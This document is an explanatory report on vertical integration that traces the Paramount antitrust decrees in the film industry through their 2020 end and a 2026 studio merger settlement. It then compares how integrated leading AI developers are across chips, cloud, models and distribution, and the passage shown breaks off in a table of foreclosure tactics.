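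Hanssen accepts that the majors cooperated to increase their joint profits and treated one another's films differently from outsiders' films. He thinks the antitrust authorities were closer to the truth than economists usually admit, but that they wrongly assumed cooperation reduced the number or quality of films. In his view, it helped audiences see more of what they liked. The studios may not have needed to own cinemas to do this, though. After the decrees, new contracts automatically extended a film's run if its weekly receipts passed a target, but Hanssen can't tell whether these worked as well as ownership had.

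### Were independents shut out?

Hanssen also argues that the studios didn't shut independents out. Warner's Wisconsin cinemas gave as much time to Paramount's and Fox's films as to Warner's own, and slightly more to MGM's. The smaller distributors' flops were more likely to run their full term, which would be unlikely if Warner was trying to drive them out. Independent cinemas took most of the money Americans spent on tickets.

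This shows that Warner treated the other seven defendants fairly. It doesn't show how Warner treated anyone else, including smaller companies such as Republic and Monogram, because all 1,950 screenings were of films released by the eight defendants. The smaller companies mostly made cheap films and serials, so Warner may have had good reasons to leave them out, but the booking sheets can't show whether it did.

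There is also evidence from the stock market. Hanssen cites a study by Arthur De Vany and Henry McMillan, who found that producers' shares fell by 4 to 12% when the Supreme Court ruled, whether or not the producer owned cinemas. If the ruling had freed producers without cinemas from unfair treatment, you'd expect their shares to go up. Television can't explain a fall within days of the ruling. But Columbia and Universal, which owned no cinemas, were defendants too. They lost the right to block-book, and hundreds of cinema owners went on to sue the eight defendants for triple damages. Investors could have been worried about those things rather than about losing a system that had treated smaller producers well.

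At least one independent producer proved in court that integration had harmed him. Samuel Goldwyn and his associates won $300,000 in damages from Fox and its cinema companies. Conant explains that the chain's buying power let it pay much lower rentals than Goldwyn's films would otherwise have earned. Eagle Lion Studios lost another case, in which it claimed that Loew's and RKO had conspired to keep its films out of New York neighbourhood cinemas.

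### Fewer films, more producers

American distributors released 425 new films in 1950 and 233 in 1960, by the industry's count, which includes foreign films. Gil (2010) notes in *An empirical investigation of the Paramount antitrust case* that production patterns changed drastically between 1940 and 1960, with the ruling in the middle. Conant mainly blames television for the shift to fewer and more expensive films. Television took over cheap entertainment, including most of the market for reruns, so cinemas needed to offer something people couldn't get at home.

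Silver thinks the break-up made the shortage worse. A studio with cinemas needs a steady supply of films to fill them, while a studio without cinemas can make fewer and charge higher rentals. He estimated how many films the industry would have released given its costs and the previous year's receipts, and found that it released fewer. Barney Balaban, the head of Paramount, denied in 1953 that his studio was limiting its output and blamed a shortage of ideas and talent. He had an interest in saying so, but he wasn't necessarily wrong.

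Conant thinks the most important change in production was the growth in independent producers. Once the majors could no longer control which films reached the best cinemas, they lost much of their hold on the people who made them. Successful actors and directors started their own companies, including First Artists, owned by Paul Newman, Barbra Streisand and Sidney Poitier, among others. Silver cites Conant's earlier book for figures on this growth. Independents made 5% of big-budget "A" films before the case, and more than half of all features by 1957. Warner's advances to independent producers rose from $1.6 million in 1946 to $25.1 million in 1956.

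Some of this growth came before the ruling. One set of rough estimates puts the number of independent producers at 40 in 1945 and 100 in 1947. Most were not fully independent, because they still relied on the old studios for money and distribution. But they now had a better choice of cinemas. After 1956 they could also make films on more controversial subjects, because the industry relaxed the self-censorship code that, according to Conant, the majors had used to keep newcomers out.

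The smaller distributors caught up as well, though much more slowly. In 1946, MGM earned $61 million in film rentals in the United States, while Columbia, Universal and United Artists earned between $23 million and $27 million each. By 1978, MGM earned the least of the seven surviving defendants, and Universal earned more than three times as much worldwide. New companies found it much harder to break in. The seven released 76% of the films that earned at least $1 million in 1970 and 89% in 1978. A national distributor needed about twenty branch offices, and by then there weren't enough films to keep many such companies busy.

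### Did the independent cinemas gain?

Independent cinema owners had complained loudest about the old system, and Conant's earlier book concluded that the break-up helped them considerably. Silver thinks they were the break-up's main victims. He estimates that cinemas lost about $109 million in 1948 prices up to 1955, because the shortage of films let distributors charge higher rentals, and that the studios lost about another $66 million. The total of $175 million is an upper limit on the net loss, since he doesn't estimate independent producers' gains.

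I wouldn't rely on these numbers very much, and neither would a cautious economist.

The cinema estimate rests on eleven yearly figures, and the link between rentals and the number of films is not statistically significant at the usual level. Silver compares the studios' average market value in the years before and after the ruling and attributes the whole 14% fall to the ruling. But their value had already dropped from $713 million in 1946 to $561 million in 1947. By his figures, the average cinema's net profit margin also fell early, from 13.6% in 1945 to 5.6% in 1948, before any studio had separated from its cinemas.

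The Cato Institute's *Internet Streaming Overcomes Paramount* argues that the ruling failed independent cinemas, but its figures are inconsistent. It says that between 1947 and 1962 the number of independents fell by more than 1,100 while the large chains gained nearly twice that number, and that independents went from nearly two-thirds of all cinemas to a third of a much smaller total. These figures can't all describe the same cinemas, because the chains' gains would have outweighed the independents' losses and made the total larger. Independents may well have lost ground, but new chains such as General Cinema grew mainly by building in the suburbs, which they could have done without a break-up.

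According to Silver and Hanssen, De Vany thinks the judges mistook sensible ways of coping with an unpredictable business for a conspiracy. He argues that successive runs were a cheap way to reach large audiences, and that minimum prices saved distributors from closely monitoring cinemas that paid them a share of receipts. He says the economists who advised the Justice Department misled the courts by applying general antitrust ideas to an industry they didn't understand.

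He is probably right that some of the banned practices had good uses, but a system of runs can be efficient and still be rigged. Those uses don't explain why some licences ranked cinemas by who operated them, or why competing studios pooled their cinemas and shared the profits.

### What is settled and what isn't

Both sides agree that independent producers gained. Silver, who thinks the ruling damaged the industry as a whole, says their good fortune is difficult to dispute. Attendance would clearly have collapsed even without the ruling. The big studios made fewer films afterwards, but how much of that drop was due to the break-up is still disputed.

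The biggest disagreement is over who paid for any lost efficiency. Gil's results suggest that filmgoers did, through higher prices. Silver thinks cinemas absorbed the cost because they were afraid to raise prices while television was taking their customers. Gil's evidence is stronger, since he compares hundreds of cinemas while Silver works from national totals. But the effect on prices may have been limited to large city-centre cinemas, and percentage rentals are a reason to expect it to be modest.

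Studies of other film markets have had mixed results. *Does Vertical Integration Enhance Non-Price Efficiency* (2019) cites three studies that found integrated distributors' films got more screens or longer runs in their own cinemas. Gil, Ho and colleagues, in *Vertical Integration in Motion Picture Industry*, found the same favouritism in China, where integrated cinemas also charged higher prices. They treat this as evidence of foreclosure. Gil has therefore found integrated cinemas cheaper in one country and more expensive in another, so ownership alone probably doesn't determine ticket prices.

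## What happened when the restrictions on studios were lifted?

The restrictions on the studios ended in two steps. In the 1980s the government and the courts let several studios buy cinema chains again. In 2020 a federal judge ended the Paramount decrees altogether. The studios bought far more cinemas after the first step than they have so far after the second.

### The studios buy cinemas again

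In 1986 Tri-Star, a studio partly owned by Columbia, bought the Loews cinema chain for about $300 million. Universal's owner, MCA, bought about half of Cineplex Odeon, a Canadian chain with many American cinemas. Paramount's parent company bought Mann Theatres, which was strongest in the western states, and Warner soon bought a half share of Paramount's cinema business. Sony acquired Loews when it took over Columbia and Tri-Star in 1989. Together the studios had stakes in roughly a tenth of American cinema screens.

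Most of these buyers didn't need a judge's permission, but Warner did, and the courts allowed its purchase. Judge Analisa Torres (2020) quoted the appeals court's 1989 ruling in *United States v. Loew's* when she ended the decrees. The appeals judges thought national television advertising had changed the business, because a studio that advertises a film nationwide wants to show it everywhere at once. The old Loew's cinema company remained under its own decree until 1992, when the trial court ended it with the government's consent.

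The 1989 reasoning also helps to explain why the studios left the cinema business without a court forcing them to sell. In the 1930s they made money by keeping a new film in a few expensive cinemas. By the 1990s they wanted thousands of screens on the opening weekend, and owning a few hundred didn't help much. Cinemas had also become a bad investment, because the chains were building huge multiplexes faster than audiences were growing, and the new cinemas drew customers away from the old ones. Paramount and Warner sold their chain in 1997, but took back a small part when the buyer went bankrupt. Sony and Universal merged theirs in 1998 to form Loews Cineplex, which went bankrupt in 2001 and passed to new owners.

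One studio, Paramount, stayed linked to cinemas throughout. National Amusements, the Redstone family's cinema chain, controlled it from 1994 until Skydance, David Ellison's film company, took over in 2025. Torres wrote in 2020 that no film distributor owned a major cinema. That may be true of Paramount in a narrow sense, since the chain's owners controlled Paramount and Paramount itself didn't own the chain.

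### Why a judge ended the decrees

In 2018 the Justice Department began reviewing its oldest antitrust judgments, most of which had no end date. Since 1979 it had limited nearly all new judgments to ten years. By 2018 the Paramount decrees covered only seven film companies: Paramount, Fox, Universal, Columbia, Warner, MGM and United Artists. All five cinema companies that the break-up created were gone. The department received more than eighty public comments, many of them against ending the decrees, but in November 2019 it asked the court to end them.

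Torres had to decide whether lifting the restrictions would serve the public interest. Under the case law, that depended on how likely the companies were to break the law in the same way again, and a mere possibility wasn't enough to keep them in place. She accepted the government's four reasons for thinking a repeat violation was unlikely.

The government argued that the decrees had served their purpose, since the conspiracy had ended long ago, and that the industry no longer suited such a conspiracy. When the court issued the decrees, the studios controlled about 4,400 screens, and most cinemas had only one screen. By 2018 the country had more than 40,000 screens, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and no company under the decrees owned a significant number of them. Big films now opened in thousands of cinemas at once, so there was no valuable first run to reserve. The decrees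 had never covered Disney, the biggest distributor in 2018, and they didn't cover Netflix, Amazon or Apple either.

The third reason was that antitrust law had changed. The decrees banned certain licensing practices outright, but courts now mostly judge such practices under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. Courts judge vertical integration the same way because it can lower costs. Finally, the government pointed out that the Sherman Act still applied, so it could prosecute any new conspiracy, and private companies could sue.

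Two groups of cinema owners, the Independent Cinema Alliance and the National Association of Theatre Owners (now called Cinema United), opposed the government in court. Other commenters feared that a studio would buy one of the three national chains, AMC, Cinemark or Regal. Torres answered that the decrees had never stopped most distributors from doing so. Companies also now have to notify the authorities before a large merger, which they didn't have to do in 1948, so the government would have a chance to object.

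The cinema owners most wanted to keep the bans on block booking and circuit dealing. Torres thought block booking was less dangerous than before, because a cinema with a dozen screens can take a studio's weak film and still have room for somebody else's. She conceded that some places may still have only one cinema with one screen. The owners also argued that the decrees set a standard that companies not bound by them followed. She replied that ending the decrees didn't make the old practices legal. But she kept the two bans for another two years, until August 2022, so that cinemas could adjust.

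Torres's answer about the conspiracy is convincing, but it doesn't fully address the cinema owners' concern that each distributor would have more bargaining power in its own negotiations. A studio can pressure a small cinema without conspiring with anyone. Torres didn't find that such pressure would be harmless, and she noted that some mergers and licensing practices might still be illegal. But a cinema owner now has to prove harm in a long and expensive case, whereas under the decrees the government only had to show that a studio had broken a rule.

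### Who could buy cinemas that couldn't before?

The 2020 order removed the approval rule for only three film companies: Warner, Fox and MGM (formerly Loew's).

| Film company | Needed court approval to buy cinemas before 2020? | Chain it bought into in the 1980s | Chain bought since the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia (now Sony) | No | Loews, through Tri-Star | Alamo Drafthouse |
| Universal | No | Cineplex Odeon | None |
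| Paramount | No | Mann | None |
| Warner | Yes | Half of Paramount's chain | None |
| Fox | Yes | None | None |
| MGM | Yes | None | None |
| Disney | No | None | None |

In June 2024 Sony bought Alamo Drafthouse, a chain of 35 cinemas. Sony's film business includes Columbia, whose decree never stopped it from buying cinemas, and Sony owned Loews for years while that decree was in force. Many news reports said the end of the decrees had made the Alamo purchase possible, but that is wrong, at least as a point of law.

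The order could still have made the purchase more attractive. Under the decree, Columbia had to license its films cinema by cinema and couldn't favour a chain it owned. Since August 2022 it has been free to make a single deal for all of Alamo's cinemas. But Sony may not have cared about this, because Alamo's 35 cinemas are less than 1% of the American total and can't do much for a film that opens on thousands of screens.

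Netflix, which was never under a decree, has also gone into cinemas on a tiny scale. It leased the Paris Theatre in New York in 2019 and bought the Egyptian Theatre in Hollywood a few months before the order.

While the government's request was pending, a National Law Review article suggested that ending the decrees might not lead to many cinema purchases, because studios investing in streaming might lack the money or the desire to buy. That forecast has held up well so far, and no studio has bought a national chain, despite fears that one would.

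This is weak evidence that studios will never want cinemas, or that it would be harmless if they did. The order lifting the restrictions came in August 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the industry. American ticket sales fell from about $11 billion in 2019 to about $2 billion in 2020 and were still below $9 billion in 2024. Alamo went through bankruptcy in 2021, and so did Regal's parent company in 2022–23. The parent company looked for a buyer for Regal, but no studio bought it, even though the approval rule no longer applied. Studios that stayed away from cinemas in those years may have thought they were a bad investment.

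Disney was free to buy a cinema chain for the whole life of the decrees and never bought a major one. Universal and Paramount were also free to buy cinemas. They did so in the 1980s, when the business looked promising, and left when it no longer did. So the ban on buying cinemas probably wasn't what kept most studios out after the 1950s. But neither these decisions nor a single small purchase can show how integration affects ticket prices or how independent cinemas fare next to an integrated chain.

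### Has block booking come back?

There isn't much evidence that studios have gone back to making cinemas take bad films to get good ones since the bans ended in August 2022. But licence terms are private, and a cinema owner who had to accept such a deal might not want to complain in public.

In August 2026 Cinema United, which represents 30,000 American screens, listed the protections it wanted before Paramount could buy Warner. Fox Business' *Movie theater group reverses course* reports that they included limits on film rentals and safeguards for cinemas' freedom in booking films. Cinema owners evidently still worry about losing that freedom, though this doesn't show that they have already lost it.

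A distributor with a very popular film may not need block booking. In 2017 Disney reportedly asked cinemas for about 65% of the receipts from a new *Star Wars* film and four weeks in their largest auditorium. Disney could ask for those terms with just one film, and the decrees didn't apply to the company.

### Streaming as a studio's own cinema

Studios have put much more money into streaming than into cinemas. A studio with its own streaming service makes films, distributes them and shows them to the public, as Paramount did in 1940. MacroLab's *Distribution & Media Antitrust*, an analysis from the University of California, San Diego, argues that streaming has made the problem of vertical integration worse by letting the big media companies bypass independent cinemas and shops.

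Torres treated streaming as a reason to worry less, because people who can watch films at home don't depend on the local cinema. Streaming has weakened any power that comes from owning cinemas, but it has also given studios a new outlet that they own completely. The old decrees didn't address this, because their licensing rules protected cinemas. When Disney started its own streaming service in 2019, no rule required it to offer its films to Netflix on fair terms.

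Distributors have also moved into production. Netflix started by distributing other companies' films and then began making its own, much as the cinema owners of First National did in 1917. Amazon, which already had a streaming service, bought MGM in 2022. Neither company needed the decrees to end before doing this.

Warner's cinemas in the 1930s needed other studios' films. A studio-owned streaming service can keep thousands of titles available at once, so it needs its rivals' films less and has more reason to keep its own exclusive.

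### Paramount buys Warner

The largest Hollywood deal since the decrees ended merged two rival studios, both defendants in the original case. The decrees wouldn't have prevented it, because they separated studios from cinemas but didn't forbid studios to merge with each other. The merger is still relevant because it shows how regulators now handle a powerful film company, and because each studio brought its own streaming services.

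In December 2025, Warner Bros. Discovery agreed to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix. Paramount, by then called Paramount Skydance, made a rival bid for all of Warner and won at $31 a share. It paid $81 billion for Warner's shares, and Warner's debts bring the total to nearly $111 billion, according to ABC News' *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant* (2026). The deal closed on 6 October 2026, and the combined company is called Skydance.

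The Justice Department cleared the merger in June 2026, as JURIST's *DOJ approves Paramount's acquisition of Warner Bros* (2026) reported. States can bring their own cases under federal antitrust law, and on 13 July California and eleven other states sued. They argued in their *Paramount Complaint* (2026) that the merger would combine two of the five major distributors into one with about 27% of the market for films that open widely, and that four companies would then control more than 85% of that market. A judge temporarily stopped the merger, and the companies agreed in July to wait until June 2027 or a ruling, whichever came first.

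The states settled on 21 September, and the judge approved the settlement on 30 September, calling it a "good faith approach" to the competition concerns, according to Law360's *Paramount Gets OK On Deal With State AGs Over Merger*. No court decided whether the merger would harm competition, and the companies denied that it broke any law.

The settlement is a consent decree, like most of the Paramount decrees, but it relies on conduct rules. *Paramount promised 30 movies a year to win Warner Bros* (McGowan, 2026) lists the main ones. The company must release at least 30 films a year in American cinemas in 2027 and 2028, and 32 a year from 2029 to 2031. At least 20 of them, and later 21, must open on 2,000 screens or more. It must make or co-produce at least half of the films itself, and at least four a year must be independent. Each film must play only in cinemas for 45 days and stay off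 subscription streaming for 90.

The old decrees limited clearances to help independent cinemas, but the 2026 decree requires something like a clearance to protect those cinemas from a studio's own streaming service.

Some of the other terms are weaker than they look. The *[Proposed] Consent Decree* (2026) defines an independent film as one that comes from producers outside the four big distributors or is based on an original screenplay. The company could therefore count a film it wrote and made itself as independent. David Ellison had already planned to release more than 30 films a year, so the main quota mostly holds him to that plan.

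If the company falls short, it must pay $30 million for each missing film, even if it makes up the shortfall within the six months allowed. If it doesn't make up the shortfall in that time, it must also sell its minority stake in Miramax, an independent film company, within another year. A company that missed its 2027 quota could therefore keep the stake until the middle of 2029. McGowan doubts that losing Miramax is much of a threat and thinks the payments matter more. But if the company expects a film to lose more than $30 million, paying the penalty is cheaper than releasing it. From the third year, the company can also ask the court to change its obligations.

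The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, had argued that a structural problem needed a structural remedy. Reich (2026), in *The Paramount-Warner Merger Is Permanent. The Guardrails for Movie Theatres Are Not*, points out that Bonta instead got promises about behaviour, with forced sales as the punishment for breaking them. The company didn't have to sell a studio or a cable channel before the merger. Reich also reports that the decree covers film rentals and cinemas' access to the company's older films, and that its protections for cinemas last five years.

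Cinema owners seem to have decided that the settlement was the best they could get. Their trade body, Cinema United, had warned in April that the merger threatened their business. By August the largest chains were offering Paramount conditional support, while smaller cinemas lacked the bargaining power to make their own deals, as Reich described in *Cinema United Didn't Back the Paramount-Warner Merger* (2026). Cinema United then endorsed the settlement. Analysts told the Associated Press they still expected less competition and higher prices for consumers.

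In 1948 the Supreme Court rejected compulsory auctions of films partly because judges would have had to decide which bid was best. Counting films is much easier, and the 2026 decree provides for a monitor to check that the company complies. But a court can count 30 films without knowing whether they are good or whether two separate studios would have made more. The first quota applies to 2027, so no one will know until 2028 whether the company has met it.

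## How integrated are the leading AI developers now?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest publicly available AI models. Of the three, only Google also owns most of the compute and distribution it relies on. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models and apps but rent most of their compute, much of it from companies that sell rival models.

The table lists the main holdings of eight companies in late 2026. "Owned" means the company controls the asset, "part-owned" means it has shares in the company that does, and "contracted" means it buys or rents from someone else. For chips, "owned" refers to the design.

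| Company | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Models | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned: TPU. Contracted: Nvidia | Owned: Google Cloud | Owned: Gemini. Part-owned: Anthropic | Owned: Search, Android, Gemini app |
| Amazon | Owned: Trainium. Contracted: Nvidia | Owned: Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Owned: Nova. Part-owned: Anthropic, OpenAI | Owned: Alexa, shopping app, AWS marketplace |
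| Microsoft | Owned: Maia. Contracted: Nvidia | Owned: Azure. Contracted: extra rented capacity | Owned: Phi. Part-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic | Owned: Windows, Office, Bing, Azure marketplace |
| Meta | Owned: MTIA. Contracted: Nvidia | Owned: mainly for its own use | Owned: Meta AI models | Owned: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| OpenAI | Owned: Jalapeño (in testing in June). Contracted: Nvidia, Cerebras | Contracted: Azure, TensorWave and others | Owned: GPT | Owned: ChatGPT. Contracted: cloud marketplaces |
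| Anthropic | Contracted: Google, Amazon, Nvidia | Contracted: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | Owned: Claude | Owned: Claude apps, Claude Code. Contracted: cloud marketplaces |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Contracted: Nvidia | Owned: Colossus 1 and 2 | Owned: Grok | Owned: X, Grok app |
| Nvidia | Owned: its graphics processors | Part-owned: CoreWeave | Owned: Nemotron. Part-owned: Anthropic, OpenAI | Deal to buy Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |

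SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company, xAI, in early 2026. xAI had already merged with X, the social network, so SpaceX now has data centres, the Grok models and a large audience. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its AI supercomputers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have their own compute, models and distribution, but a company can still be weak in one of these layers. Microsoft has its own models, yet it launched its AI version of Bing on OpenAI's GPT-4. Amazon reportedly used Claude when it rebuilt Alexa, its voice assistant.

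### What the cloud companies got for their money

The best evidence on ties short of ownership comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in January 2024 ordered the companies in three partnerships to hand over contracts and internal documents. By the time its staff reported a year later, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

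According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the cloud companies received shares in the developers or rights to their profits in return, along with a cut of revenue in more than one partnership. According to press reports that FTC staff cite, the cut included sales through the developer's own API, so a cloud company could earn money even from customers who never used its cloud.

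The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. The staff called this "circular spending." If Amazon invests $4 billion and Anthropic spends $4 billion at AWS, Amazon has in effect paid for its Anthropic shares with computing power. One cloud company said it was taking little risk because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the developer ran out of money.

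The partnerships varied in how exclusive they were. Besides OpenAI's commitment to Azure, at least one partnership had a parity clause, which stopped a developer from releasing a new model through its own API before the model was on its partner's cloud, or from keeping much better models for its direct customers. The clause resembles the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose, except that it protected only the investor.

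The cloud companies also learned a lot about the developers they competed with. Several of the deals gave them access to the developers' models and training methods, and engineers from one company could work inside the other. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures. A cloud company, possibly the same one, planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

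The FTC blacked out most of the names, so readers usually can't tell which company had which right. The companies' evidence stops in September 2024, and the staff didn't judge whether any of the deals broke the law. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak disagreed with part of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

### Less exclusive, but much bigger

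Cloud exclusivity has mostly ended. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell its products on any cloud. Anthropic sells Claude on all three of the biggest clouds, according to a company statement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state fund that invests in it. AWS is still Anthropic's primary cloud and training partner.

Spending commitments have grown much larger. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026, before its IPO.

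| Cloud company | Anthropic's commitment in the FTC study | Minimum in the November 2026 filing | Period of the new deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $3 billion | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $4 billion | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Not in the study | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract early only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Microsoft's contract is a little looser because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

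Investment in Anthropic has grown alongside its spending on compute. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists $5 billion from Amazon in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones. In November 2025, Microsoft had promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, as part of a deal in which Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure.

These investors have very little formal power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. A company belonging to the co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the board. So Amazon can't use its shares to tell Anthropic what to do. Any pressure would have to come through the contracts or Anthropic's need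 for Amazon's machines.

Some arrangements don't fit well in any column of the first table. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing vehicle that bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic, so neither Google nor Anthropic owns them. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the vehicle's roughly $35 billion of debt.

### What dependence looks like from Anthropic's side

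Anthropic's total commitments are more than three times what it owes the three clouds. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company disclosed about $895.4 billion of commitments in its 2 November filing, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and at that rate it would take about thirteen years of revenue to cover the total.

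Anthropic's compute payments are spread over nearly two decades, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) lists $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the money may never fall due, because $213.8 billion of an earlier $895.4 billion total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

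Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that by June 2026 they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice.

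Signing fewer long contracts could make compute more expensive or leave a developer short of it. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term terms, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said the company plans for a slow-growth case to reduce the risk of buying too much.

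A developer that built its own data centres would face much of the same risk, because it would have to spend the money before knowing how many customers it would get. But Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all make models, so the more Claude sells, the more Anthropic pays the makers of Gemini and Grok. SpaceX can also cancel its contract with Anthropic on ninety days' notice, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, and so can Anthropic.

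Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, and its size gives it more. Its $110 billion commitment is about 19% of AWS's contracted future business, by Sean's calculation, so Amazon would hurt itself badly by driving Anthropic away. A small developer that rents a few thousand chips has no such leverage over its supplier.

### How concentrated is each layer?

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Four companies with 25% each give 4 × 625, or 2,500, and a single company with the whole market gives 10,000. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

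Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same figure, which is easier to picture.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
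| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for the chips themselves, but one company sells about 86% of them, and that share alone would add about 7,400 to the index. He concludes that public debate focuses on models while the real bottlenecks are further up the supply chain, mostly in foreign companies that American antitrust law can't reach. None of the eight companies in the first table owns the packaging or printing steps, so they all depend on the same few suppliers for them.

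His figures for the upper layers are fairly safe, because nobody disputes that TSMC and ASML dominate. The figure for models is much weaker because it comes from one day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, had about 66% of the activity there. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT's app or see Gemini's answers in Google Search, so the market for consumer chatbots could be far more concentrated than 1,150 implies.

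The cloud figure measures revenue from renting out computing power, so it leaves out data centres that companies run for their own use. This excludes the machines on which Google trains Gemini and nearly all of Meta's data centres, although these make Meta one of the largest owners of compute in the world. The figure also depends on the definition of the market. The OECD put the top three cloud companies' share at 74% in 2023, compared with the 63% given here for 2025.

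Even perfect market-share figures for each layer would not show vertical integration. Suppose three cloud companies each have a third of their market, and three independent developers each have a third of theirs. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 3,333 at both layers. If each cloud company buys one developer, six independent companies become three, and every developer's cloud provider is either its parent or a rival, but the index stays the same at both layers. The index also doesn't account for part-ownership. Google and Anthropic count as separate competitors in models, even though Google owns part of Anthropic and profits from both.

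### Which way things are moving

Developers are moving into compute. OpenAI has designed a chip, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic has also committed to a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, which the landlord is due to deliver in 2027 and 2028. A lease that long is close to ownership in practice, since Anthropic would control the site for longer than any chip in it is likely to last.

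Chip and cloud companies are in turn moving into models. Nvidia, which grew rich by selling chips to every developer, now owns shares in two of the three leading ones. Its deal for Hugging Face would also bring it closer to the people who use models.

But these companies are also trading with their rivals more freely than they did two years ago. In January 2025 the FTC's staff wrote that customers could use Google's AI chips only through Google's cloud, which made it hard for developers who relied on them to leave. By October 2026 OpenAI was planning to buy the chips.

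## Does owning several layers serve customers or shut out rivals?

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models to companies that make coding tools, and it also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Owning both the model and the tool can make Claude Code cheaper and better, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to treat competing tools badly. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have the same incentive wherever they supply companies they also compete with.

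### What customers could gain

OpenAI expects that designing its chips and models together will make its answers cheaper, but its chip was still in testing in June. Some of the benefit is available without ownership, since Anthropic uses chips that Google and Amazon designed. To measure what ownership adds, you would have to compare the cost of running the same model on a company's own chips, including the cost of designing them, with the cost of running it on rented ones. Rental prices alone aren't enough, because they include the owner's profit.

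An integrated company can also charge one mark-up where two separate companies would each add their own. The best measurements come from Gil, who found that cinemas owned by studios charged lower prices. The obvious AI example is Cursor, a popular coding tool that has relied on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, points out that these suppliers sell competing products and that relying on them squeezes Cursor's profits. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes business customers moving to Claude Code in July 2026 because of Cursor's price rises. Cursor may have become expensive because of the double mark-up, or because its suppliers were overcharging it to help their own tools.

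Integration can make it easier to pay for data centres, since a company with a profitable search engine can spend its profits on them and be sure of at least one customer. IDC (2026), a market research company, argues that SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gave the tool immediate access to computing power it would otherwise have had to compete for. But Anthropic has arranged hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute through contracts without being bought, and its founders and trustees kept control. A small start-up probably couldn't get such terms.

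The last gain is protection from hold-up, in which a supplier waits until a customer has built its business around the supplier's product, then demands more money or threatens to leave. Anthropic faces some of this risk because SpaceX can cancel their compute contract on ninety days' notice. Buying the supplier removes the risk for the buyer, but it can increase the risk for the supplier's other customers, who then depend on a competitor.

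### How an integrated company can shut rivals out

An integrated company can use several methods against a rival that is also its customer. Each has a cost.

| Method | What the company could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | Users who leave the rival for its own product | All its sales to that rival |
| Slowing or rationing service | Users who get tired of the rival's product | Sales, if the rival notices and changes supplier |
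| Raising the price | More money per sale, and users who find the rival too expensive | Sales to rivals who find a cheaper supplier |
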